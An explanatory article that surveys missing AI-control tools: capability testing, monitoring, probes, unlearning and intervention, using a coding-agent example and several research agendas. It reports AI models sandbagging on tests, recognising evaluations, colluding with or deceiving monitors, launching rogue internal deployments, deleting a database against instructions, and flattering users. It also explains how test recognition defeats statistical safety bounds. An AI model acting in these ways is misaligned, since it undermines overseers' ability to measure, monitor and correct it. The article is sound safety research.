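# Tools for controlling AI systems that safety researchers still lack

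## What control tools are and when a tool counts as missing

AI control is the work of keeping an AI system from causing serious harm even if its aims differ from its developers'. It mostly concerns AI agents, systems that plan and act on a computer (writing files, running programs, visiting websites) with little or no human supervision. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term in December 2023, according to a 2025 explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The first conference on the subject took place in March 2025, and later that year the US government's AI Action Plan recommended federal work on it.

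To control AI systems, researchers need tests that show what a model can do, programs that monitor it while it runs, methods for reading or changing what goes on inside it, and ways to stop it. Some of these tools exist only as proposals, some work only in experiments, and some work well enough but are rarely used. Researchers disagree about which of these gaps matters most.

### A coding agent on a company's own computers

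AI companies already let AI agents write and run code on company machines. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI governs Codex, its coding agent, in its own engineering work. Codex runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that fixes which folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. To act outside the sandbox, it needs approval from a person or a second AI agent. The second agent receives the planned action and some recent context, approves low-risk actions, and stops riskier ones unless the user has clearly authorised them. Codex can reach a list of expected websites, cannot reach certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Separate rules allow common harmless commands and hold or block dangerous ones. OpenAI also logs the user's requests, the approvals, the results of each action and the network decisions. When a security alert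 goes off, another AI system reads those logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

All this is sensible protection against mistakes. But what would the company need to know and be able to do to stay safe if the agent's aims were bad?

To rely on its sandbox and reviewing agent against a coding agent with bad aims, OpenAI would need to know whether the agent is good enough at hacking to get out of the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves a harmful action that looks harmless, and whether the reviewer might cooperate with the agent it reviews. The sandbox also doesn't protect against flaws hidden in the agent's code, because people eventually take that code out and run it somewhere important. OpenAI uses its logs to work out why Codex did something, but an agent with bad aims might keep its real reasons out of them.

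CSET describes two harms an agent could cause inside an AI company. It could use the company's computers to run unauthorised experiments (an "internal rogue deployment"), or it could tamper with the training of later models so that they share its aims. Cruder failures have already happened. One agent deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which METR describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Such a deployment would be far less serious than a catastrophe, but the finding makes a coding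 agent with bad aims more than a hypothetical concern.

### Control and alignment, capability and propensity

Alignment means making an AI system's own aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. According to CSET, alignment tries to ensure that an agent never attempts a harmful action, and control tries to ensure that any such attempt fails. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary for it. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but strong enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control. The paper adds that how strong the safeguards must be depends on how capable the system is, and that researchers dispute whether any would be enough for a highly capable one.

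*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses "control" more loosely, to cover any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention to keep it behaving as desired. Redwood Research's *AI Control* sets a stricter standard, under which an AI counts as controlled only if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned. OpenAI's approvals and logs for the coding agent already count as control in the broader sense. They meet Redwood's standard only if they would prevent an agent from causing damage even when it was trying to get around them.

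A second distinction, independent of the first, is between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a loss of control would take both, and that its likelihood and severity also depend on the deployment setting: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A coding agent that could wipe a database but has no tendency to do so causes no harm, at least until that tendency changes, and neither does an agent with a strong tendency but no access.

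Under Redwood Research's strict definition, control has to hold whatever the model's aims are. Redwood concludes that a developer can test control by measuring whether the model is able to subvert the safeguards, without measuring whether it would. Propensity is much harder to measure than ability. A tester can instruct a model to attack the safeguards as hard as it can and see what happens, but no instruction will reveal what the model would do unprompted, months from now, on a task nobody foresaw.

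A capability test, however, measures ability only if the model tries. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Redwood's approach therefore still needs good elicitation, meaning the prompting, equipping or training that makes a test show a model's full ability. The approach replaces a very hard measurement with one that is less hard but still difficult.

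Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-replication. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. No study earned a high grade for carrying over to real use, and they suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to earn one for the most dangerous properties. The models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grades describe the state of the evidence better than they describe current models.

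### Three grounds for calling a system safe

*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems published by Anthropic's alignment researchers in January 2025, gives three possible grounds for believing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The system may be unable to cause one, it may be able to but be aligned well enough not to, or the developer may have put safeguards around it that would prevent it from succeeding even if it tried.

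*Safety Cases* (2024) had already made much the same division, using the example of a person who won't steal a diamond because they are an infant, honest, or in jail. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper also allows such an argument to rest on deference, where a sufficiently credible AI adviser vouches for the system, though no AI at the time came close to that standard.

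Each ground needs its own tools. To claim that the coding agent cannot do the harm, the company needs capability tests with strong elicitation and some way to detect sandbagging. If the tests show that the agent can do the harm, the company might also try to remove the dangerous ability. In early 2025 Anthropic called inability the main reason for thinking that AI systems posed no catastrophic risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability at first, then have to give it up as systems crossed successive capability thresholds and the stakes rose. The prediction is coming true. Casper and Mindermann note that by July 2026 several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a "high" level of risk in biology or in cyberattacks.

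Claiming that a model is aligned requires evidence about its propensities that holds outside the test. Anthropic asks what would make a developer comfortable widely deploying a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Good behaviour in more tests helps only so far, because a model that recognises tests could pass all of them. Researchers therefore want to examine what produces the behaviour, through the model's written reasoning or its internal states.

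To support a claim that its safeguards would hold, a company needs sandboxes, monitors and ways to intervene. It also needs measurement, which is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's account, control suits systems that could cause a catastrophe if unrestrained but could not get past a careful developer's restraints. A company cannot know that its agent still fits that description without testing how well the agent attacks the safeguards.

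In practice, companies argue from all three grounds at once. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers Claude Opus 4.6, which the company was then using heavily for its own coding. In it, Anthropic argues that the model probably has no dangerous, coherent goals, that it is not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about its goals, and that monitoring and security controls are also in place. Anthropic reasoned similarly in a 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

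Using several grounds adds some safety, but less than it would if the grounds were independent. Evidence that a model has good aims counts only if the model is bad at deceiving its examiners, so a failure to measure deception would undermine both the alignment ground and the inability ground. A single missing tool can therefore weaken more than one ground.

### Five jobs for tools

Sorted by what they do for the company with the coding agent, the tools have five jobs.

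Before the agent gets its permissions, evaluators measure whether it can break out of a sandbox or hide a flaw in working code, and whether it tends to do either.

Monitoring happens while the agent works. A monitor is a program, model or person that checks another AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal states for harm. The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, is often the best thing to check, since a plan to do damage may appear there in plain English. But the written reasoning is not always the real reasoning. Casper and Mindermann mention models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had in fact taken from a hint, such as the right choice in a multiple-choice test always being "B".

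The third job is reading internal states. A model processes text by turning the words into long lists of numbers, which it transforms repeatedly to produce the next word. These intermediate numbers are its activations. They change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. People can't interpret activations just by looking at them, but researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property from them, such as whether the model is writing insecure code. Anthropic sees activations as useful because they reflect the model's actual processing and are hard for the model to control. A probe that runs continuously on the coding agent is also a monitor, so this job overlaps with the previous one. More ambitiously, researchers try to find out what a model is thinking without deciding beforehand what to look for.

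Editing changes the model's knowledge or beliefs, mainly through finetuning, which adjusts a finished model's parameters by training it further on additional data. A company could try to remove the coding agent's knowledge of how to attack computer networks (unlearning), or plant a belief in it by training it on many documents that treat the belief as true.

Control also requires intervening once a monitor raises an alarm. The company can shut the agent down, but this is impractical if the alarm goes off fifty times a day. CSET describes several less drastic responses, drawn from a Redwood Research paper called *Ctrl-Z*. The system can ask the same agent to try the step again and run the new attempt if it looks harmless. If repeated attempts look suspicious in the same way, they are evidence against the agent. The company can also have an older, weaker and better-understood model suggest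 another way of doing the task, or it can call a person. But a company running thousands of agents around the clock doesn't have enough employees to check every change. Some interventions come before any alarm. The oldest is to give the agent as few permissions as it needs, for example by letting it propose changes to the company's code but having a human decide whether to adopt them.

### Four stages of readiness

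When researchers call a tool missing, they can mean quite different things. It helps to place each tool at one of four stages:

1. Proposed. Someone has described the tool and given a reason to expect it to work.
2. Shown in a laboratory. It has worked in an experiment, perhaps on a small model or on a model with a deliberately planted fault.
3. Reliable on current leading models, including uncooperative ones. It still works when the model sandbags, writes misleading reasoning or tries to fool the monitor.
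4. In routine use. Developers apply it as a matter of course to the systems they actually run.

Mathematical guarantees about the behaviour of a leading model are still only a proposal, and Casper and Mindermann say that current methods cannot provide strong ones. Unlearning has not progressed beyond the laboratory. It suppresses dangerous knowledge in experiments, but even the versions built to resist tampering fail after several hundred steps of finetuning intended to recover that knowledge. Sandboxes and approval rules for coding agents are in routine use, at least at OpenAI.

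Tools do not always pass through these stages in order. Nearly every developer runs capability tests, though with very uneven rigour, so these tests are in routine use. But Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy for uncooperative models, the ones that matter most here. Monitoring is also nearly universal among leading systems, but it is still open to deliberate attack. A tool can therefore count as missing even if a company uses it every day, because the company may not be able to rely on it if its agent has bad aims.

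Sometimes a suitable tool exists but isn't used. Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The deleted database fits that description. An agent without permission to alter live data could not have deleted it, and restricting permissions is one of the oldest ideas in computer security, but the company relied too heavily on an instruction instead.

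## What research agendas and inventories list as missing

An AI company, a nonprofit, a government institute, a research firm and an international group of scientists have published the main lists of safety tools and research they think the field still needs. The lists overlap a good deal, but the organisations chose their entries in very different ways, which affects how much it means when a tool appears on one list and not on another.

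### How the authors chose their entries

Anthropic compiled its January 2025 list by asking the members of its Alignment Science team to write up open problems they thought important, then sorting the answers into broad categories. It called the result a "tasting menu". Many entries describe work the team would like to see done but has no capacity to do, and some describe work it is already doing, so the list isn't a plan of the company's own research. An entry shows only that someone at a leading developer thought the problem important, and a tool's absence from the list means very little.

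Redwood Research's *An overview of areas of control work* lists eight areas, roughly in order of how much investment its author thinks each deserves. The author puts building settings for control tests first and would give it about a third of the field's resources. A setting is a simulated piece of work with rules, in which one team plays an AI trying to do damage and another team tries to stop it. Many people can use a good setting to try out safeguards, but there are too few good ones. The author calls the division into areas imperfect and somewhat arbitrary.

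The UK government comes closest to having a method for finding gaps. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* focuses on risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where advanced AI makes them worse and a government body is well placed to help. To find missing tools, the institute's staff sketch a safety case for a system and look for claims that nobody can yet support. One sketch argues that a hypothetical AI agent inside an AI company would not leak sensitive information. The argument holds only if testers have drawn out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the test results. The institute keeps part of its agenda private because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can't tell what the published list leaves out.

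The July 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus combines proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other attempts to set research priorities. Its writers revised it over several rounds of comments from a steering committee and the participants in a conference that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, academics and members of civil society groups. Casper and Mindermann report a high level of agreement on the priorities but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank them. A document that has to satisfy so many people tends to include most reasonable proposals, so the inclusion of a tool is weak evidence that it should come first.

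*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, by Arb Research, is an inventory of existing work. It covers the year to November 2025 and has about 800 links, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition. The reviewers gathered more than 3,000 candidate links, grouped the ones they kept into research agendas, and asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best. They spent only about two hours on each entry and left out security and resilience.

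Arb Research's review can't include tools that nobody has started work on, but it does show where the effort goes. It lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, which breaks a model's activations into parts that people can interpret, and six on safeguards that run alongside a model while people use it. These are selected public papers and posts, and companies may keep much of their work on safeguards private, so the real difference could be smaller. The largest workforce the review mentions, with more than 500 full-time staff, does alignment work, adjusting models' outputs to make them behave better.

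Funders have to choose between research areas, so they have more reason to rank them. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, lists 21 areas. It marks its favourites with a star and those where proposals must meet a high standard with a dagger. One starred area covers both jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own rules) and unintentional misalignment.

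### What changed in Singapore between 2025 and 2026

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus show how the perceived gaps changed in a year. The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prepare for AI failures and misuse, limit the damage, and recover. Casper and Mindermann explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

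Many tools for resilience lie outside AI companies, largely because some models have publicly downloadable weights (the parameters that training produces). By common benchmarks, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Anyone who downloads one can disable its safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. The tools include screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software vulnerabilities faster, sharing reports of AI incidents, and tracing online actions back to the AI agent that took them.

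Evaluation awareness had also become a practical problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Casper and Mindermann leave open how well future models will recognise a well-designed test. They want tests with fewer giveaways and fewer loopholes, since models that exploit loopholes are now a leading concern among evaluation builders. They also want secure access for third parties, so that they can detect and neutralise evaluation awareness.

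The other new problem is that developers increasingly use AI systems for internal oversight, including safety evaluations, and their staff may struggle to understand or verify that oversight. Casper and Mindermann call the unverified alignment of these AI overseers a core research gap. Even basic measures of automation inside AI companies need more work, including how research effort is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety research keeps up with automated capability research.

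They also caution that research into overseeing very capable systems is not automatically good for safety, because a company that gets better at it could use the methods to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

Parts of the older lists are also out of date. Redwood Research reasoned that models were not yet risky, so directly measuring the risk they posed had little value. METR's 2026 finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment weakens that argument. The AI Security Institute wrote that leading developers had only minimal control measures. It said these were arguably enough for the models of the time, but it did not expect them to keep working on far more capable ones.

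### Which tools appear on which lists

No organisation assigned the stages in this table. They apply the four stages of readiness to what researchers report about each tool.

| Missing tool | Job | Who names it | Stage | What is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests that predict real-world performance | Measure | Anthropic, Casper and Mindermann, AI Security Institute, Arb Research | Routine use, but unreliable | Results that carry over from the test to real work |
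| Tests that still work if a model sandbags or recognises them | Measure | Casper and Mindermann, Redwood Research, AI Security Institute, Arb Research | Laboratory | Realistic test inputs, and elicitation that teaches the model nothing new |
| Monitors that withstand deliberate evasion | Monitor | Anthropic, Casper and Mindermann, Redwood Research, AI Security Institute, Arb Research | Routine use, but unreliable | Resistance to attack and collusion, at a low cost |
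| Ways to keep the chain of thought honest | Monitor | Anthropic, Casper and Mindermann | Laboratory | A dependable way to tell when written reasoning matches the real reasoning |
| Human auditing of known quality | Monitor | Redwood Research, AI Security Institute | Routine use, but little tested | Experiments with real reviewers |
| Probes that work on real cases | Read internal states | Anthropic, Redwood Research, AI Security Institute, Arb Research | Laboratory, with some early use | Evidence that probes trained on artificial examples catch genuine misbehaviour |
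| A detector for inputs that only the stronger of two models understands | Read internal states | Anthropic | Proposed | Nearly everything, including first experiments |
| Unlearning that lasts | Edit | Anthropic, Casper and Mindermann, Redwood Research, AI Security Institute, Arb Research | Laboratory | Removal that survives further training and spares other abilities |
| Planting false beliefs | Edit | Redwood Research | Laboratory | Documents that a model can't recognise as fake |
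| A rehearsed process for escalation and shutdown | Intervene | Redwood Research, Casper and Mindermann | Proposed, with parts in use | A quick route from one person's alarm to strong action |
| Tools for groups of agents | Measure, monitor, intervene | Anthropic, Casper and Mindermann, Redwood Research, AI Security Institute, Arb Research | Laboratory | Methods that work on leading models, and tests that reveal group failures |
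| Checks on AI overseers | Measure, monitor | Casper and Mindermann, Redwood Research | Proposed | A way to establish which models people can trust to oversee others |
| Agent identity and tracing | Monitor, intervene | Casper and Mindermann | Early use | Common standards that agent providers follow |

Unlearning is the clearest point of agreement. In January 2025 Anthropic called the problem largely unsolved, and 18 months later Casper and Mindermann described robust removal as a persistent challenge. Anthropic wants a model that behaves almost as if it had never seen the dangerous material, even after someone trains it further to restore the knowledge. Redwood Research gives more weight to the side effects, because AI companies have to be willing to use the method. It expects some of this research will need to happen inside those companies.

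Keeping dangerous material out of the training data may work better than removing the knowledge later. Casper and Mindermann cite an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after the main training did. It's unclear which other abilities filtering would work for.

Measurement is also on every list, but the gaps described differ. Anthropic wants tests that could settle expert disagreements about what AI systems can do. It complains that models soon reach the top of many benchmarks, while their real-world impact often lags behind their scores. The AI Security Institute finds the science of measurement immature, with no agreed methods and haphazard data analysis. Casper and Mindermann emphasise that testers see only the worst behaviour they manage to provoke, so tests can set only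 a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which led it to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

Redwood Research considers mainstream tests of abilities such as hacking useful but doesn't think control is a reason for more people to work on them. It wants a way to get a model's best effort without teaching it anything. Prompting may not be enough if the model refuses or deliberately underperforms. Training may draw out an ability the model already has, but it may also create a new one. This matters less for misuse, since an attacker could train the model in the same way, but control researchers need to know what the model could already do by itself.

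Anthropic's main worry about monitoring is that failures will cluster in the cases where the agent behaves maliciously, because the agent deceives the monitor or colludes with it. A good average score wouldn't reveal this, since a monitor could correctly judge thousands of ordinary actions and still approve an act of sabotage.

Human auditors are a natural backup, but how well they do the job is largely unknown. The AI Security Institute says previous research has mostly used AI models as stand-ins for them. It wants studies of real auditors that show how much the results depend on their skills, software and time. Redwood Research also considers human auditing poorly explored, and warns that auditors may stop paying attention and may vary widely in how much they notice. This gap seems surprising, since many safeguards end with a person deciding whether to approve something.

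Views on probes have shifted somewhat. In early 2025, Anthropic saw "signs of life" but thought the method needed more research before companies could rely on it in their products. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that some developers had begun to monitor models' internal processing while the models ran, but found it unclear how often newer ways of reading internal states beat simple ones. Redwood Research expects poor generalisation to new cases to cause more of the difficulty with probes than models deliberately fooling them. If that's right, better training examples for probes would fix much of the problem.

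### Groups of agents and AI overseers

Individually aligned agents can still do harm together. Anthropic compares this to coordination failures in human society and suggests that AI groups might also need governance, with rules about who may do what and rewards for cooperation. It thinks such rules could be learned by watching agents interact. Casper and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty of testing for this with a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may still be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because they don't behave exactly like people. Such failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Older research on multi-agent systems has made progress on cooperation, but researchers have not yet transferred its techniques to leading AI models.

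The AI Security Institute and Redwood Research are more concerned that agents will cooperate too well. Both want to know whether agents could coordinate an attack without communicating openly, or cover for each other when one of them is the monitor. An agent that is better at predicting what other agents will do may be better at avoiding accidents with them, but also better at colluding. A tool for groups of agents would have to help them avoid accidents without making collusion easier, and the lists contain little on how to do this.

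Many control schemes have a weaker, trusted model watch a stronger one, so developers must decide which models to trust. Redwood Research suggests measuring whether a model could come up with a good enough plan to defeat the safeguards, and do so reliably enough to avoid getting caught. If it couldn't, developers might treat it as trusted whatever its aims. The test would depend on drawing out the model's full abilities. Redwood also wants to make trusted models better at monitoring now, because current models may be about as capable as a model can be and still be trusted.

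### Tools that only one list singles out

Of these agendas and inventories, only Redwood Research's has a separate entry for making models believe false facts. Control researchers could use fake documents to plant such beliefs, and fake situations to see what a model does when it thinks a chance to cause harm is real. Both depend on fooling the model. Redwood thinks models may become far better than people at telling real documents from fake ones, partly because they already understand some aspects of language better than people do. It therefore wants researchers to measure how well models detect fakes while developing more convincing ones.

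Redwood also proposes experiments in which people play the untrusted AI. These would test whether an organisation can get useful research out of someone who is secretly trying to sabotage it. People with different views of control disagree sharply about this. Redwood's main reason for using people was that AI agents could not yet handle long tasks on their own. Agents have since become much more autonomous, which weakens that reason, but the experiments would still show how much sabotage a skilled adversary could get past reviewers.

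Only Anthropic proposes looking for inputs that a strong model can interpret and a weak one can't, so that the weak model would fail to predict the strong model's behaviour. As far as its team knew, nobody had explored this. It could matter whenever a weaker model monitors a stronger one, because the monitor would be most likely to miss something on such inputs.

The AI Security Institute plans statistical software for evaluations with very little data. Tests of agents on long tasks are expensive, so evaluators may have only a few runs to judge a model by. If a model does something harmful once in ten thousand attempts, a test of a hundred attempts will probably miss it.

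A tool that appears on only one list isn't necessarily less valuable, because the lists differ in scope. Redwood wrote only about control, while the Singapore contributors also covered the infrastructure that society will need for AI agents. Agent identity is part of that infrastructure, so it's unsurprising that Redwood's list, which is about controlling agents inside AI companies, doesn't mention it.

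### No common measure of readiness

None of these lists rates tools on a common scale of readiness. Casper and Mindermann come closest, with a short note on recent progress, advantages and challenges for most research areas. Arb Research labels many research agendas by how difficult they assume alignment will be, from average to worst case, but the labels don't indicate whether the methods work. Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy rank areas by how much they want to see work done on them, and an area can rank highly because it is promising, neglected or urgent.

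Researchers who list missing tools also rarely say how good a tool would have to be. For a monitor, they would need to specify a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate against an agent of a given ability, along with a cost that a company would accept. Anthropic, for example, wrote that activation monitors were not yet reliable enough for production use, but did not say what error rate would be low enough.

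## The view that measuring capabilities comes first

Developers decide how strong their safeguards must be based on what a model can do. A sandbox has to hold an agent with a certain level of skill at hacking, and a monitor has to catch one with a certain level of skill at hiding things. If a company underestimates those skills, it will make both safeguards too weak, and it may not find out until they fail. This is the main argument for improving capability tests before any other tool.

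OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on one measurement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all of its work with tools, required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and paused any work that didn't comply. An earlier security incident had already led OpenAI to tighten some controls, but it would have had much less reason to add the rest if it had estimated the model's ability to be lower.

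Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that if a model hides its abilities in a test, its developer may release it with too few safeguards, and neither users nor outside evaluators will know about the risk.

### Does control depend on capability tests?

Critics argue that Redwood Research's approach to control inherits the weaknesses of capability tests. The approach plans for a model with bad aims, but it still requires testing whether a model can get past the safeguards. If a model has a skill that nobody thought to test, the team attacking the safeguards on its behalf won't use that skill, so the safeguards will seem to hold. There are often several routes to the same harmful end, and a poor score on some of them is weak evidence about the others. The critics also say that being 70% sure is nowhere near enough, because the defender has to block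 every route.

Language models can infer a lot about people from their writing. A model could, for example, be better than any human at exploiting one weakness in one kind of reader without being a better persuader overall, and a general test of persuasion would probably miss this.

Defenders of control concede that control tests need good capability tests, and that drawing out a model's abilities is probably the hardest technical part of those tests. But they think the capability tests can be less thorough than critics suppose. A company worried about misuse has to consider every trick that users might discover over the next few years, whereas a company worried about its own agent only has to draw out the abilities the agent could use unaided, on its first attempt, and without writing down an incriminating plan. A hidden ability isn't yet a threat if nobody, including the model, knows how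 to use it.

The defenders also argue that safeguards can still work if they have one gap. If there are ten equally promising ways to get past the safeguards and the company can stop nine, an agent that doesn't know which one is open has a 90% chance of getting caught on its first try. And safeguards that stop nine methods without having been tailored to them will often stop the tenth.

This arithmetic only works if the agent has to guess. An agent that could quietly probe the safeguards, or read the code that runs them, would do much better than one in ten, so somebody also has to measure how well it can do this. An AI might also have an ability so unlike human ones that no human team would think of using it. One researcher who defends control put the chance of this at 10 to 20% for the first AI systems useful enough to transform society, but expected warning signs.

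Recent evidence gives each side some support. The case for control depended on the assumption that AI systems would become extremely useful for research before they became far better than people at dangerous skills such as hacking. GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability somewhat weakens that assumption, although a model can break into well-protected systems without being far better than the best human hackers. On the other hand, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the model may be able to evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the abilities that matter for control are narrower than the model's full abilities, as the defenders supposed.

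A company can also avoid some measurement by assuming the worst, for example by treating every model above some general level of ability as potentially dangerous. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but the critics are right that it doesn't help much in deciding how strong those safeguards have to be.

### How testers draw out a model's abilities

Elicitation usually starts with easy methods and moves on to more intrusive ones. Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent can find and exploit a security flaw. Testers begin with prompting, which includes rewording the request, adding worked examples, letting the model reason for longer, and repeating the attempt many times. In notes on an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

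Next, the testers give the model tools. A model that fails at a task in conversation may succeed once it can run a program, read the error message and try again. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common kind of hacking test, the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer, which is very hard to do without tools.

Refusals also make capabilities harder to measure. If a model declines to write an exploit, its score is the same as if it didn't know how. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply even with harmful requests. If they don't have one, they can count each refusal as a success, which will overstate the model's ability but is safer than understating it.

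Finetuning goes further by training the model on examples of the task. Testers can also change the model's activations or parameters directly, such as by adding a little random noise. Noise should make an honest model perform worse. If the model performs better, the noise may have disrupted whatever was suppressing the ability. Taylor and colleagues got ambiguous results when they tried this, possibly because noise also brings out abilities that a model wasn't using well.

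In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much the intrusive methods add. They took 65 versions of a small open model from which researchers had tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or parameters.

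In one of the more successful versions, removing the knowledge had cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt raised it to only 28%, but the best change to the model's internals raised it to 66%, so testers who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. Across the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of finetuning did at least as well as the best prompt 64 times, and at least as well as a private method from the UK's AI Security Institute 60 times.

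Finetuning can also teach a model something new, as Redwood Research warns. That probably isn't the main reason the scores rose, because very little training brought them to roughly the original model's level and no higher. A more serious limitation is that all the versions came from one small model. Testing a leading model this way also requires access to its internals, which an outside evaluator can get only from the developer.

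### Why failed attempts prove so little

Testers know a model can do a task once it succeeds, but a failure tells them only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that much effort. They can't try everything. Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) than particles in the known universe. The best score anyone has obtained is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, even in OpenAI's tests at maximum effort. Those tests may show the most that OpenAI's current methods can draw out, but someone with a better method could draw out more.

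Repeating a test does reduce one source of uncertainty, which is luck. Suppose the coding agent tries to escape from a sandbox 100 times and never succeeds. Let *p* be its chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, the tester looks for the value at which that result would happen only 5% of the time:

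(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an agent fails all 100 attempts at a task, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. After 300 failures with no successes, the bound falls to about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Even 1% is a loose bound for an agent that has many opportunities to escape. With 10,000 opportunities, the company couldn't rule out about 100 escapes. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it would have to watch the agent fail to escape about 30,000 times.

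The calculation also assumes that the agent tries as hard in the test as it would in real use. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the tests and deliberately fails those. Its success rate in testing is then (1 − *r*)*p*, and the calculation gives a bound on that rate. To get a bound on *p* itself, the tester has to divide that bound by 1 − *r*. The table shows the bound on *p* that 100 failures would then give.

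| Share of tests the agent recognises and deliberately fails | 95% upper bound on its real success rate after 100 failures |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Half | 6% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 97% or more | Almost no limit |

More attempts help only if the agent sometimes fails to recognise the test. An agent that recognised every test could deliberately fail any number of them and still be able to escape. To interpret a low score, testers need to know whether the model is underperforming on purpose and how often it can tell that it is being tested.

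### Catching a model that holds back

Taylor and colleagues set up a contest to test whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. These two underperformed on at least one test unless their input contained a password, so the red team could use the password to prove that the hidden ability was still there. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers from the models' performance on reasoning, coding, hacking, science questions and tic-tac-toe.

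In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes trained to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three benign models and announced that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The benign model it suspected most was a copy of its own small reference model, padded to look larger. The team was 95% confident that this model was sandbagging, partly because it expected a bigger model to perform better. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the team probably exaggerated that figure.

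The probes did better than the other methods. They indicated deception in Cedar on many of the tests, but harmless habits also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each test, it finetuned a model on a single correct answer from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The same training would have exposed the other sandbagger on the hacking test, but the team ran out of time. It classified two of the five models correctly, still worse than chance.

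This kind of training removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it, because benign models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on the science questions. On the hacking test, training raised the second sandbagger's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so a tester could easily have overestimated how much ability that model was hiding. Taylor and colleagues still recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid underestimating a model.

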